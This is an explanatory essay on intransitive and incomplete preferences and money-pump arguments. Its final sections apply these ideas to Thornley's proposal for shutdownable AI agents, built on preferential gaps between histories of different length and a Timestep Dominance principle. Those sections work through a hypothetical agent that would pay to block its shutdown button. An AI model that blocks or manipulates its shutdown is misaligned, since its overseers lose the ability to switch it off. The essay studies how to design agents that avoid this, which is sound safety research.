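Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, but prefers Z to X. These outcomes don't form indifference classes, because Y would have to share a class with both X and Z, which can't be in the same class. If the agent starts with Z, swaps it for Y and then swaps Y for X, it is indifferent to each swap but ends with an outcome it likes less than Z. With more outcomes, a long enough series of such swaps could take it from the best outcome to the worst.

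If we replace X, Y and Z with B, C and B+, the pairwise choices are the same as in Eliaz and Ok's method. An agent that fails the improvement test may just be bad at telling similar values apart. To distinguish this from being unable to compare the options, the observer can improve each option in turn. Suppose the agent notices both improvements, so that B+ > B and C+ > C. If its threshold is fixed, it must then prefer B+ to C or C+ to B. If B is worth at least as much as C, then B+ exceeds C by more than the threshold. If C is worth more, then C+ exceeds B by more than the threshold.

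Thornley's two careers fail this stronger test. Someone comparing two salaries for the same job cares about an extra dollar, but adding a dollar to either career doesn't settle the choice between them, so a fixed threshold can't explain the lack of preference.

A stricter definition of a tie makes indifference transitive again. In Ok and Tserenjigmid's version, two outcomes tie only if the agent can't tell them apart and each is indistinguishable from exactly the same other outcomes. The agent can't tell Y from X or Z, but it can tell X from Z, so no two of the three tie. The ranking now puts Z above X and treats the other two pairs as incomparable. The agent could also use comparisons with a third outcome to choose better. Z is noticeably better than X and Y isn't, which is a reason to think that Z is worth more than Y.

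### The money pump for transitivity

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility by describing how an agent that violates it could lose out. For transitivity, he changes the coffee example slightly. A woman can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three, so her preferences form a cycle. Like the agent that paid to swap dice, she will pay to end up where she started. She swaps one lump for three, then three for two, and then pays a cent to swap two for one. If she knows the offers in advance, she can avoid the loss. She foresees that taking two lumps would lead her to pay for one, and she prefers three lumps to one, so she stops at three.

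Foresight does not protect her from a different series of offers. First, she can pay a cent for a cup with one lump, or go on. If she goes on, she can take two lumps for free, or go on again. At the end, she can have one lump or three, both free. She knows she would take three at the end, so she would stop at two before that. Her first choice is therefore between one lump for a cent and two lumps for free. She pays the cent, although she could have had one lump for free by going on to the end. She could avoid this only by planning to take one lump at the end and sticking to the plan when she would rather have three. Gustafsson also argues against relying on such resolve.

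These pumps work against agents with cyclic preferences, but an agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle. It may prefer X to Y and Y to Z but be unable to compare X with Z. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality permits this because it requires only Suzumura consistency, not completeness or transitivity. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if, whenever each outcome in a chain is at least as good as the next, the agent does not strictly prefer the last outcome to the first. Luce's example violates this condition if we treat the unnoticed differences as indifference, because then X ≥ Y ≥ Z and Z > X. There is no such chain if we instead treat those outcomes as ones the agent cannot compare.

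### The money pump for completeness

A similar argument applies to an agent that prefers B+ to B but can't compare either with C:

1. It has B+, and someone offers C. It has no preference, so it may swap.
2. It now has C, and someone offers B. It again has no preference, so it may swap.
3. It has B, which it likes less than the B+ it started with. It would pay a cent to get B+ back.

The woman with the coffee prefers every swap she makes, whereas this agent's preferences allow the first two swaps but don't require them. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can't compel it to accept a sure loss, and invulnerable if it avoids every series of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off. To be invulnerable, the agent with B+ needs a rule for handling gaps in its preferences.

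Thornley proposed a simple rule in *There are no coherence theorems*, which is that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it turned down earlier. When the agent swaps B+ for C, it turns down B+, so it must then refuse B, which is worse than B+. It ends with C, which is not worse than what it started with. Thornley concluded that the threat of such losses doesn't show that an agent must have complete preferences.

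One commenter replied that an agent with no preference between two goods wouldn't object to swapping one for the other, so a trader could still lead it through a series of trades. This assumes that the agent ignores its earlier choices, which the rule forbids. A second objection was that adopting the rule amounts to acquiring a preference for C over B. Thornley answered that the rule never makes agents change their preferences or act against them.

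The strength of the second objection depends on how long the agent remembers what it has turned down. If it remembers forever, then after turning down B+ once, it will never again take B when it could have C, as if it preferred C. If it forgets at the end of each series of offers, it can take B in the next series. The rule also needs an exception for cases where everything still available is worse than something the agent turned down.

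Petersen worked out a more general rule for agents that plan ahead. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objected that such an agent chooses among incomparable plans at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, so the incompleteness would matter only for that first choice.

### A committee whose members can veto

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that accepts a swap only if no member objects. In this model, an agent with no preference between B and C won't trade either one for the other, whereas Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent would sometimes choose B and sometimes C.

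The veto explains why the starting point matters, and it prevents the completeness pump because the second member vetoes trading C for B. But if the committee considers only one swap at a time, it can miss an improvement. Suppose the agent from the table of utilities has B and can get B+ only by taking C first. The first member vetoes C because its utility would fall from 4 to 2, so the agent keeps B, although both members would be better off with B+.

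Wentworth and David Lorell later argued, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that these agents tend toward complete preferences because their members gain from making agreements in advance. Suppose a fair coin will leave the agent with C and a chance to swap it for B+, or with B and a chance to swap it for C+. Once the coin has landed, the member that would lose 1 unit of utility vetoes the swap. Before the toss, each member expects a utility of 3 without swaps and 4 if the committee always swaps, so both gain by giving up their vetoes. The agent then chooses as if it were maximizing the sum of the two utilities. The lotteries with and without swaps are the same as those in Hare's two boxes.

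Thornley objected that the argument considers only a short-sighted veto rule, and that an agent can avoid bad series of choices in other ways. Both sides are partly right. If an agent has finitely many utility functions and can randomize, any plan that no other plan does better than on every function also maximizes some weighted average of them, so an observer who sees only that plan can describe it with a single utility function. But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights, so the observer can't predict which of these plans the agent will choose.

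### Gaps between histories of different length

Thornley wants to use gaps to build AI agents that people can switch off. Such an agent should do useful work without preventing or causing the pressing of its shutdown button. He proposes that it have no preference between any two histories in which shutdown comes at different times. It would still have preferences between histories in which shutdown comes at the same time, such as preferring to earn more money.

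If the agent's preferences form a weak order, it can be indifferent between a short history and at most one of several long histories that it ranks strictly. Suppose it earns $1, $2, $3 and $4 respectively in four long histories, and someone shuts it down early in a short one. If the short history ties with the $2 history, the improvement test implies that the agent prefers the $3 and $4 histories to the short one, and the short one to the $1 history. The agent would therefore have a reason to prevent shutdown in some situations and to cause it in others. A preferential gap avoids this because the agent can lack a preference between the short history and all four long ones. The gap can also survive small changes in payoffs, unlike the exact balance in Armstrong's utility indifference.

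Real actions usually change the chance of each history instead of selecting one. In an example of Thornley's, the agent can leave the button alone or pay 1 unit of utility to block it:

| Action | Total utility if shut down early | Total utility if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected total utility will block the button. Thornley therefore adds a principle, Timestep Dominance, under which the agent prefers one action to another if the first gives at least as much expected total utility for every possible shutdown time and more for at least one. Leaving the button alone is better by 1 in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. The argument requires that interfering with the button always uses up something the agent values, which Thornley thinks people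 can ensure.

The principle doesn't settle every choice. Spending 1 unit now to earn 3 later is worse than not spending if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so neither option dominates. A useful agent has to make such investments, and any further rule it uses to decide on them must not give it a reason to delay shutdown.

To train such agents, Thornley suggests reducing the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses histories of the same length, which encourages it to choose between lengths at random. He and his colleagues tried this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, where simple agents moving around small grids learned to collect rewards effectively and to vary the length at random. This is early evidence that the training method works, but only for very simple agents. Random choice is also consistent with indifference between the lengths, so the important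 test is whether the agent still chooses at random when one length offers more reward.

The critic of Petersen's rule doubted that gaps in an agent's preferences would keep it safe. The critic argued that, once switched on, the agent settles on a plan in which the button gets pressed or one in which it doesn't, and then acts as if it preferred that plan. The objection is serious if the plan includes a particular time of shutdown. If the agent instead applied Timestep Dominance again at every step, it wouldn't accept a loss to keep to that time.

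Wentworth and Lorell's argument about agreements also has less force here. We can picture a committee with one member for each possible time of shutdown, each caring only about how well things go if shutdown comes at its time. No member would gain from making its time more likely, so none would have reason to bargain over the button. They might still bargain over resources, because spending money early benefits some members and saving it benefits others.
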